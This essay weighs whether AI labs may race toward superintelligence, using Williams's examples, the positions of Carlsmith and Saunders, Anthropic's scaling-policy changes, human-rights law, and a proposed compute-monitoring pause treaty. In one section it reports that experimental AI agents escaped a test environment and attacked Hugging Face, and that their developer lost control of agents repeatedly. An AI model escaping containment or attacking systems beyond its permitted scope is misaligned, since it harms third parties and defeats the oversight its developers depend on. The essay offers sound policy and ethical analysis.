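The best-known example of this disagreement is in *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find a job. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the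 job will then go to another young chemist, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

Utilitarians, who are consequentialists about well-being, should tell George to take the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thinks many people would doubt that this answer is right, let alone obvious. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that one of his objections is to "negative responsibility", the doctrine that makes us responsible for things other people do. If George refuses, the chemist who does the research instead will be responsible for it.

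Williams puts more weight on a second objection, that thinking like a utilitarian is incompatible with keeping one's integrity. This objection is less useful to critics of AI, who need only the point about responsibility. A founder who has dreamed of building superintelligence since childhood betrays no commitment by building it, but the people it endangers have the same complaint as if the founder had agonised over the decision.

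George also differs from the careful lab in an important way. He would fill a post that exists anyway, and he would help by working slowly. The lab adds a new competitor to the race and has to work about as fast as its rivals to have an even chance of finishing first. George would be a closer match to the lab if he had to promise to produce as many weapons as the other chemist.

Williams's other example is more favorable to the lab. Pedro, a captain's subordinate, will kill twenty captives unless Jim, a visitor, kills one of them. Williams allows that the utilitarian answer, that Jim should kill the one, may be right, although he doubts that it is obviously right. The captive Jim shoots would have died anyway, and the lab could likewise say that the people it endangers were already in danger.

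### Reducing a risk or replacing it

In the example, everyone's risk of death falls from 20% to 15%. The careful lab might say that it has therefore reduced risk without imposing any.

Whether this is true depends on how the two systems would fail. Suppose the failures are independent, so that a flaw in one system doesn't change the chance of a flaw in the other. The careful lab then has a 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 9% chance of launching a safe system in place of a lethal one, which would save everyone. But it also has a 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4% chance of launching a lethal system in place of a safe one, which would kill eight billion people who would have lived if the lab had stayed out.

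Now suppose the careful lab's system would be lethal only if the rival's would have been too. Entering the race then has a 5% chance of saving everyone and no chance of killing anyone who would otherwise have survived. That makes the lab much more like Jim. Developers use similar methods, so their systems would probably share some flaws but not all.

Even a large reduction in risk does not usually replace consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. The best precedent for the careful lab is an emergency, like the approaching asteroid that seemed to justify launching a risky rocket even if someone objected. People who are about to die have little reason to care whether the threat comes from an asteroid or a reckless company. Threshold deontology, the view that constraints give way once the stakes on the other side are large enough, would explain why the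 rocket is permissible, and 400 million expected lives is a large stake.

But a rival company, unlike an asteroid, can respond to what others do. It might stop if others did, and it may be hurrying partly because the careful lab is catching up, so the careful lab may be responsible for some of the 20%. If the careful lab finishes first, it has to decide again whether to launch, and it can hardly justify launching by citing a rival that is years behind. The emergency exception therefore depends on evidence that the rival will build the system soon and that nobody can stop the rival in a less dangerous way.

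### Why Carlsmith would not shut Anthropic down

Carlsmith does not think the benefits of superintelligence justify building it now, so the only justifications left appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. Some of these are also bad, such as wanting to be "part of the action" because superintelligence will be built regardless.

Carlsmith's pessimism comes partly from spending much of a year writing up the most promising plan for making superintelligence safe, which Carlsmith summarizes as getting lucky or having AIs solve the problem. Getting lucky means finding that safety doesn't require a rapid, major scientific advance. Otherwise, people would have to get that advance from AIs whose work they struggle to check and which might be working against them. They would have to do this under commercial and political pressure, without being able to learn from their worst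 failures by trying again.

Carlsmith proposes coordinated restraint, so that nobody builds superintelligence until people understand much better how to do so safely. In a wiser and better coordinated world, no company would be allowed to try today. In the actual world, Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should support efforts to restrain everyone and be extremely careful about the risk its own work adds, but does not conclude that it should shut down alone. At some point it may be right for the company to drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or published safety research. Carlsmith would like to be more confident that Anthropic would do this despite the commercial pressure.

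One objection is that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every developer to follow. The race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. Some decision theorists think you should cooperate with a player who reasons as you do, since your choices will probably match. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will keep building AI whatever anyone else does, so their choices would not match Anthropic's.

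That is a good answer to someone who thinks Anthropic's restraint would spread, but a weaker one to the rights-based argument, which doesn't require restraint to be effective. A person can refuse to join a robbery without believing that the robbery will fail. Carlsmith says that how to act without global restraint is a complicated question, and doesn't claim to have settled it.

### Every racer can cite the others

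Suppose three labs each believe that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and each continues only because the other two would. All three are right about the others, and together they impose a risk that none of them wanted. If the public complains to any one lab, that lab can blame the other two. Mowshowitz raises a similar problem about promises to pause in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asking why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

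However, if a lab really continues only because of its rivals, it has no excuse once they are all willing to stop, and it should be working hard to bring that about. It also can't assume that they are unwilling. When Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026).

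In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and proposed common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Labs would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response, published the company's own measurements and offered to work on shared ones. Both companies want to slow the race rather than end it, but it is now harder for either to claim that the other would never cooperate.

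Many developers are more worried about China. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown, partly because the pause would show China that the offer is serious. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Racing would then be a last resort, which fits the emergency exception much better than racing first and hoping for talks later.

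### Tests for a justified race

Saunders offers a way to tell a justified race from an excuse. He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people because you think the world will be better off if you win than if your rival does. He thinks this describes the major Western labs, at least for anyone who believes slower progress would be better.

A racer should write down in advance what would make it stop, such as gaining a comfortable lead or finding that its rival has become less dangerous. A lab could stop without closing, by shifting its work from making models more capable to making them more reliable. Saunders hopes he would have acted like the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who resigned from the Manhattan Project once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb. Albert Einstein, who had helped alert President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible, later said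 he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

Racers also need accurate information about each other. A competitor that seems close behind may be keeping up only by copying the leader, in which case it might never overtake. Anyone who cites China as a reason to race should rely on people who track the construction of Chinese data centres, not on a vague fear of China.

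Saunders then asks how much worse it would be if the rival won. He thinks some Western labs would be more responsible than others, but is unsure how large the difference is or how long it would last. He is afraid of an authoritarian state developing dangerous AI, but more afraid that both sides will cut corners to beat each other.

Saunders also expects racers to make serious attempts at alternatives. Negotiation takes few resources compared with racing, and it cannot succeed unless someone tries it. A country could attract its rival's best researchers by making immigration easier, or labs could compete to build the most reliable model instead of the most capable one. He even considers sabotage, like the wartime operations against heavy-water production in occupied Norway, but only by governments and only against a reckless party. When he worked at OpenAI, he saw no serious attempt to meet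 these tests, though he later gave the company partial credit for one alternative that did not succeed.

His rule for all high-risk decisions is harder to satisfy, because it requires anyone who imposes a significant risk on others to have overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He says benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are not enough, but ten times might be. In the example with independent failures, the careful lab has a 9% chance of saving everyone and a 4% chance of killing people who would otherwise have lived, a ratio of only 2.25. The ratio could be higher if the lab's system would fail only when its rival's would, but the lab would need strong evidence of that.

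Someone who believes in a strict constraint will say that passing all these tests still doesn't give a lab permission. But a lab that fails them can't use the replaceability defence, because it hasn't shown that its rivals leave it no better choice.

### When developers say they would stop

Throughout 2025, Anthropic had a stricter policy than the one Carlsmith defends. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, the developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace". One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing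 ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defends the change and points out that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In the discussion of the post, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and argued that a commitment a company can change at any time is no commitment. Karnofsky answered that there was much less political will to slow AI down than he had hoped. Another critic objected that developers help to create that will, and should be telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. This seems right, because a developer that calls a pause hopeless makes one less likely and so gives itself a better excuse for not pausing.

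The new policy contains a formal version of the replaceability defence, called "marginal risk analysis". Anthropic can argue that its systems add relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If it relies on this argument when the overall risk is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. These safeguards are useful and resemble some of Saunders's tests. But other companies' risks are unavoidable only if nobody can stop those companies, and supporters of a pause dispute that.

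Anthropic made a further conditional promise in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which said that a pause by one lab would change which company led but achieve much less than a coordinated pause. Amodei added another condition in November. The table lists the main conditions under which the company has said it would hold back. A "highly capable" model here is one that could speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

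| When | Condition | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Until February 2026 | It can't put the required safeguards in place in time | Pause |
| February 2026 | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
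| February 2026 | There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| June 2026 | Other developers at or near the frontier verifiably slow down or pause | It "expects" to slow down or temporarily pause too |
| November 2026 | It comes to believe that building AI safely is impossible | Stop |

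Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, though this does not require it to pause.

The second condition puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Anthropic must hold back only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, so uncertainty allows it to continue. Saunders would require evidence that a competitor is close before anyone may race. Saunders's rule is better for people who have not consented to the risk.

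Amodei also has reasons for continuing besides replaceability. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of its great benefits and partly because he thinks safe AI is possible. He does want to slow down, with companies, democratic governments and eventually China coordinating. But if he thinks a pause would be undesirable even if everyone joined it, he can't justify continuing just by pointing to what rivals would do. He also needs to show that the benefits justify the risk, which Carlsmith denies, and that they justify it even without the consent of the people exposed to it.

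OpenAI has put more emphasis on governments. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development*, report its view that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. That is a good reason for governments to act, but it leaves open what a company may do before they do.

### Working for a developer, or supporting one

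Most people who help build AI, such as engineers, investors and safety researchers, don't decide whether their company races, but they can still ask whether helping it is wrong. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *What Deontological Bars?* describes a dispute over this within the AI safety movement. Some people want to help the least irresponsible lab win, while others suspect that this breaks a "deontological bar", a rule that forbids an act even when it seems likely to do good.

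Alexander mentions a poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they could get away with being only 90% as brutal as their average colleague. Taking the job would have good consequences for the prisoners, but many people would still refuse it.

To decide when such a bar applies, Alexander first asks what would happen if everyone did the same. This fails because it implies that Ukraine should disband its army. A world without armies would be peaceful, but a country that disarmed alone might not survive. He then suggests that you should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has already broken down and following it would mean cooperating while your enemy defects. By this test, people may support the more careful AI companies, because tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies and investors have put in hundreds of billions of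 dollars. Alexander notes that taking the job as a guard would also pass the test.

This serious problem arises because the test depends on what other wrongdoers are doing and leaves out the victims. A prisoner's right not to be beaten doesn't lapse because beatings are common. A kind man's decision to become a guard would be much easier to defend if the prisoners had begged him to do it. AI companies could ask the public whether it wants another, more careful competitor in the race, but they haven't.

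One reply to Alexander is that a bar of this kind must depend on what the person believes, since a bar that ignored beliefs would just be a form of consequentialism. On this view, an engineer who sincerely thinks AI is harmless does not violate the bar by working for a lab, even if the lab goes on to destroy the world. The engineer has made a factual mistake, and critics should say so instead of accusing the engineer of breaking a rule.

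This is a fair point about blame, but accepting it would give people a reason to avoid learning about the danger, especially if their salaries depended on it. It would be better to ask what they have good evidence to believe. In any case, the reply does not excuse people like Carlsmith or Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who both put the risk at 10% or more.

Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic to help write the document on how its model Claude should think and behave. Carlsmith says that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so joining a harmful company is normally harmful, but a person's particular work can have the opposite effect. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though with less confidence than one would like, and that it can be right to work for a lab even if it does more harm than good. To judge whether a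 constraint forbids such work, Carlsmith relies mostly on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers at AI companies are acting rightly.

That intuition is easiest to share when the work itself puts nobody at risk. A mechanic who repairs the brakes on a drunk driver's car has only made the roads safer if the driver would have gone out anyway. But if the driver would have stayed at home with broken brakes, the repair made the journey possible, and a mechanic who knew this shares responsibility for it. A safety researcher is in the second position if the company would not have launched without the research. Engineers who make the models more capable have a weaker defence in either case, because their work adds to the danger directly.

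Carlsmith acknowledges that joining a lab may also lend the company undeserved trust, distort the employee's judgement or make it harder to speak freely. Anthropic agreed beforehand that Carlsmith could write about AI without its approval, except about work done for the company. One reader still found the post an excellent case for not taking the job, and thought Carlsmith should campaign for an international treaty instead. That option matters because George had few other jobs to choose from, while a well-known AI researcher usually has many.

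People who agree about the danger have made different choices. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that its staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, the company's alignment lead, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Trent. Saunders advises employees to watch for signs that they can no longer keep to their own principles, such as managers hiding important information or never seriously considering alternatives to racing. He thinks the safest default for employees who see such signs is to leave, as he did.

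## From a developer's duty to a pause enforced by governments

An engineer who resigns from an AI company no longer helps to endanger anyone, but the company can hire a replacement. A government could stop every developer in the country at once. Step 6 of the argument is that it should, which does not follow from the claim that developers are doing wrong.

McCarthy's view of when force is justified supports part of the step from a developer's duty to an enforced pause, because it allows governments to stop developers who are impermissibly infringing people's rights. But being allowed to stop someone does not mean being required to. For example, a passer-by may grab the gun from a man about to play Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. Most people would forgive one who was too frightened to try, but not a police officer who stood and watched.

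Governments are in the officer's position, because they forbid people from defending themselves. Someone who broke into a data centre to unplug a dangerous model would probably go to prison. Nozick argued that an organisation that stops people from enforcing their own rights owes them protection in return. The missing step is therefore a state's duty to protect people against threats from private parties.

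A developer who stops has done what the constraint requires, even if rivals keep everyone in danger. A government has to make people safer, so it has more reason to care what rivals will do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American president could fairly object that six months of safety is too little to justify halting an industry, but that is also a strong reason to seek an agreement with China, which could protect people for much longer.

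### The right to life in human rights treaties

International law already contains a duty of this kind. The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in the European, American and African human rights treaties. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden add that it is part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. This matters for China, which has signed the covenant but, unlike the United States, has not ratified it. Custom clearly forbids states to kill people arbitrarily, but it is less clear that it also requires them to regulate companies.

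The ban on arbitrary killing does little to restrain AI companies because it binds only governments and people acting for them. In 2011, the United Nations asked businesses to respect human rights in a set of principles it adopted, but these are not legally binding.

However, states must also protect people's lives from others, including private companies. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, says in General Comment 36 that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations that can result in loss of life", and that a state can breach it even if nobody dies.

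This is close to step 1. In the earlier example, a secret laboratory ran a 5% risk of killing everyone but harmed nobody. A government that knew about the experiment and let it go ahead may have violated everyone's right to life, although the laboratory broke no human rights treaty.

### What courts have held

The three professors conclude that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. They infer this from rulings about more familiar dangers. The European Court of Human Rights decided the first five cases in the table, and the Human Rights Committee decided the last.

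| Case | Danger | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) | A teacher who was obsessed with a pupil killed the pupil's father | Police must act on a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life, if they know or ought to know of it. No violation |
| *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) | An explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people | Turkey violated the right to life |
| *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) | Mudslides hit a town | Russia violated the right to life, although the threat was natural |
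| *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) | A gold mine used cyanide near people's homes | Romania violated the right to private and family life by failing to assess the risks properly and inform the public |
| *Kolyadenko v. Russia* (2012) | Water released from a reservoir flooded homes | Russia violated the right to life, although the people who complained had survived |
| *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) | Rising seas threaten islands in the Torres Strait | The Committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away, but found no violation of the right to life |

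The test in *Osman* would be hard for critics of AI to meet, because a catastrophe may be years away and threatens no one in particular. The professors think this test is too narrow for threats to a whole society. The rubbish tip and reservoir cases support their view, since the court required governments to regulate dangerous activities even without knowing in advance which residents would die.

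But rubbish tips are known to explode and reservoirs to flood, and experts had warned the Turkish authorities about that particular tip two years earlier. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence or any deaths caused by one. The professors respond to this lack of evidence with the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration states for environmental damage. Under this principle, when a threat is serious or irreversible, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

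The professors argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law and so applies to AI, but their best evidence concerns the environment. General Comment 36 endorses precaution in its discussion of climate change and environmental degradation, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights did the same in 2017. The professors also want developers to have to prove that their systems are safe, because developers know most about them. They concede that this version of the principle lacks enough international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof this way in a dispute over pulp mills.

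Critics of AI might do better to rely on foreseeability. When people who build AI systems publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, a government can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. None of these rulings sets a minimum probability. A government that sincerely put the risk at one in a million could deny that the duty applies, but it would have to explain why it trusted its own estimate over the developers'.

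A weaker form of the precautionary principle is also useful, because it permits governments to act without requiring them to. Judges at the World Trade Organization have accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it restricts a product to protect health. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted a pause would not have to wait for most AI researchers to agree.

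### People in other countries

The Inter-American Court also said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad caused by activities on its territory. The professors think this principle clearly covers AI. But the court was giving an advisory opinion about the environment, and the United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights.

Other authorities have been more cautious. In 2024 the European Court rejected a climate change complaint that six young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because the applicants were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The United States has long denied that the covenant protects people outside its territory. The nurse in Lagos, whom no developer has asked for consent, would therefore struggle to hold the American government to its duty.

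This matters less for extinction than for pollution. A factory may poison only the people across the border, but a superintelligence that killed every Nigerian would probably kill every American too. The American government can't protect its own citizens from extinction without also protecting the nurse. But if Congress accepted a 5% risk because Americans stood to gain most from winning the race, a duty owed only to Americans would give the nurse no grounds to object.

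Nigeria's government also has a duty to protect her, but it can't inspect a laboratory in California. It could at least demand information. In a 2001 dispute between Ireland and Britain over a British nuclear fuel plant, an international tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to share information about the risks and cooperate in dealing with them. The professors argue that precaution about AI would require similar cooperation.

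### Whether the duty requires a pause

A state can usually choose how to protect people. The European Court requires states to have laws and officials that effectively deter threats to life, including rules for licensing and supervising dangerous activities. A licensing system for AI might therefore satisfy the right to life without a pause. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* does not specify what form regulation should take.

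The professors argue that no aim could justify AI development if people lost control of it and died out. That is true, but developers claim only that medical progress justifies a risk of extinction. To justify a pause rather than just regulation, critics have to show that no milder measure would make people safe enough.

Scher and colleagues try to show this by pointing out that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". An aviation inspector can approve a new wing because engineers know how wings fail. An inspector of superintelligence would have no such knowledge and would have to guess or refuse every application. Refusing every application would amount to a pause, while guessing would mean the government was failing in its duty.

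The legal argument gives less support to the demand for consent. A government that made AI safe enough would meet its duty under the right to life, even if it never asked anyone's permission. The *Tătar* ruling comes closest to requiring permission, because the court faulted Romania partly for not telling people about the danger, but telling people about a danger is much less than letting them refuse it.

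### When enforcement is proportionate

Governments enforce a pause by coercing people, and people have rights against governments as well as companies. The Human Rights Committee calls a killing arbitrary if it has no basis in law, if it is disproportionate to its aim, or if less harmful means would have worked. These tests also make sense for milder kinds of coercion.

A pause takes away developers' freedom to train the systems they want. If the earlier steps of the argument are right, they were never entitled to endanger everyone without permission, so they have little ground for complaint when a government stops them. Other people may have a stronger complaint, because a pause could also restrict a biologist who trains a model to recognise crop diseases or a student who wants to publish a faster training method. It may even prevent patients like Maria from being saved. None of these people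 has endangered anyone, so a government needs strong reasons to impose large burdens on them.

Inspecting data centres would be fairly easy to justify. Governments already inspect slaughterhouses and nuclear power stations, and training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors could concentrate on a few large buildings. Policing research is much harder to justify. A new training method may exist only in a scientist's notebook, and a government determined to find it might have to read the scientist's messages.

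Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". Some of those harms would themselves violate rights. For example, enforcement could become oppressive, since officials who can search any computer for forbidden training runs can also search it for evidence of dissent. People would then live at the officials' discretion, which is the same complaint critics make about AI companies. A pause needs courts that can overrule inspectors, published limits on what inspectors may look for, and penalties for those who abuse their powers.

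Another possible harm is war. Suppose a country outside an international agreement starts building a superintelligence that has a 5% chance of killing everyone. Other countries could destroy the data centre with missiles, but the attack would have a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed two billion people. It would prevent 400 million expected deaths (5% of 8 billion) and cause 20 million (1% of 2 billion). A consequentialist who accepted these figures and saw no better option would attack.

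The attack is harder to justify on the rights-based case, which holds that favourable odds don't entitle a company to gamble with other people's lives. The same reasoning applies to an air force. The attack would expose the average person to a 0.25% risk of death in a nuclear war without their consent. It would also kill people at the data centre, including cleaners and electricians who had no say in the centre's purpose.

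The attackers could reply that they are defending the same people they endanger, as with the rocket and the asteroid. This is a much better excuse than any the developers have. But the emergency exception applies only when nothing less dangerous would work, and governments have many other options, such as negotiation, sanctions and cutting off the supply of chips. A threat to bomb data centres is also hard to limit once other countries start making it. Critics who want to keep war as a last resort should say how they would know that nothing less dangerous would work.

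### The draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement that shows how governments might enforce a pause. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would be useless if countries could cheat in secret, so most of the plan is about finding and monitoring chips. Governments would trace existing chips through company reports, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory.

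Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking. The United States and China could each verify the other's compliance independently.

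The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms could make models more dangerous without larger training runs. Authorities would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers and taking reports from whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary.

The rules on chips are fairly proportionate. Hardly anyone owns half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and small training runs would need no approval. The limit on large runs is deliberately cautious, since nobody knows how much computation is dangerous and developers keep getting more out of the same amount. The restrictions on research and the power to disrupt foreign projects are more worrying, because they could do more harm to people who have endangered nobody. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that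 the agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present race creates more.

Their stated condition for ending the halt is that AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, which requires solving the main problems of alignment. This condition covers safety but not consent, whereas the 2025 statement on superintelligence also required public support. Safety alone would satisfy step 5 if the remaining risk were low enough, because people have no right to veto trivial risks.

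Suppose that after 20 years of research the risk has fallen to 1%, which is fairly low but not trivial, and the American and Chinese governments, impatient for the benefits, declare the technology safe. They would be accepting 80 million expected deaths, so lifting the halt should need much broader agreement than theirs. Countries that signed the agreement would have authorised the halt, but not necessarily whatever came after it.

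### Where the law stands in December 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. Since then governments have become more worried about AI, but most of their measures concern developers' openness and care and don't require developers to get permission. In September 2026 President Trump brought together several top executives, and they signed an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

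The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, still only a bill, comes closest to treating the imposition of risk as a wrong. According to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), it would ban developing or deploying superintelligence, whether or not the system had hurt anyone. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

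The bill is stricter than the rights-based argument in one respect. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the ban as permanent, so even proof of safety or worldwide consent would not lift it unless Congress changed the law. The bill also defines superintelligence very broadly, as any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet this definition already, and 20 years in prison is a harsh penalty for building systems that even critics think carry little risk of extinction. Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

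California has instead sued OpenAI. In July 2026 the company's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, calls the attack foreseeable and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

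California argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This theory suits the critics better than negligence, because a court can order someone to remove a public nuisance, such as a building about to collapse, before it injures anybody. In its complaint, the state also objects that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments.

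Even so, California's complaint is that OpenAI ran the experiments without adequate safeguards and misled people about it, not that it lacked the public's permission. If OpenAI had tested the same models in a secure environment and described the risks honestly, most of the case would disappear. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

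The Paris Call is a declaration on AI safety from November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as its first signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not the United States or China. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build ways of shutting their models down, even during training. They don't promise to stop if the risk is too high. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the French safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth.

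The governments that signed also recognise a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Clarifying this would help the victims of an AI cyberattack, but it would not help people killed in an extinction.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that the makers of AI should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). His appeals are not binding, and he leaves office at the end of December.

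Guterres said the aim was not to stop innovation, but that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety" (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). If governments took that literally and step 2 is right, they would have to halt work on superintelligence. He came closer than the Paris signatories to the issue of consent by saying countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)).

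Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to an AI company's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of sale. For ordinary AI products, the switch would give Barbados something like a patient's right to withdraw from treatment, but it would not protect Barbadians from a superintelligence running in another country, which their government could not switch off.

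## How a pause ranks under different moral standards

Governments that halt AI development have to decide when to let it resume. Scher and colleagues think a halt could last for decades, while Bostrom's models usually favour a delay of less than ten years. They differ partly because they disagree about how fast safety research can go. But people who agree about that can still want pauses of very different lengths because they hold different moral views.

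Suppose a government can launch superintelligence now, with a 20% risk of killing everyone. Five years of safety research would cut the risk to 5%, and 50 years would cut it to 0.1%. The government could also decide never to launch. These numbers are invented to make the moral views easier to compare.

| Option | Risk of universal death from AI | Expected years for the average living person | Order of the launches on the total view | Allowed without authorisation if the limit is one in a million? | Allowed without authorisation if the limit is 1%? |
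|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20% | 1,120 | Third | No | No |
| Launch after 5 years | 5% | 1,178 | Second | No | No |
| Launch after 50 years | 0.1% | 429 | First | No | Yes |
| Never launch | None | 40 | Depends on further assumptions | Yes | Yes |

The expected years come from Bostrom's simplest timing model, with his usual figures of 40 and 1,400 years, constant death rates before and after the launch, and no discounting of distant years. If the launch comes after t years and carries a risk p, the average person's expected years are

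40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p) × 1,400.

The total is the time they can expect to live before the launch, plus their chance of reaching it multiplied by what they would gain. For the five-year delay, that is 4.7 + 0.882 × 0.95 × 1,400, or about 1,178.

### What is best for people alive now

On the person-affecting view, the five-year delay is best. The average person would have a 12% chance of dying before the launch, but the launch's chance of success would rise from 80% to 95%. Waiting another 45 years would raise it only to 99.9%, and the average person would have a 71% chance of having died by then. If the risk of failure fell by the same fraction each year during the first five years, the best time to launch would be after about 3.3 years, when the risk would still be 8%.

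Some people care less about the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, as in several of Bostrom's models, the four options are worth about 26, 28, 19 and 18 years. The ranking stays the same, but the 50-year pause is now barely better than never launching.

The short delay is less attractive if it might never end. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) fears this in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. AI has advanced quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and wolajacy thinks this momentum would be hard to restart after a pause. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of an extremely long stop low, and compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

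This disagreement matters a lot on the person-affecting view. A 5% chance that the five-year pause became permanent would eliminate nearly all of its advantage over launching now (0.95 × 1,178 + 0.05 × 40 ≈ 1,121). Grace is probably right that people would not forget about something so valuable. But a long slump that stretched the pause to 15 years would leave the average person with only about 955 expected years, even if the risk had fallen to 2% by then.

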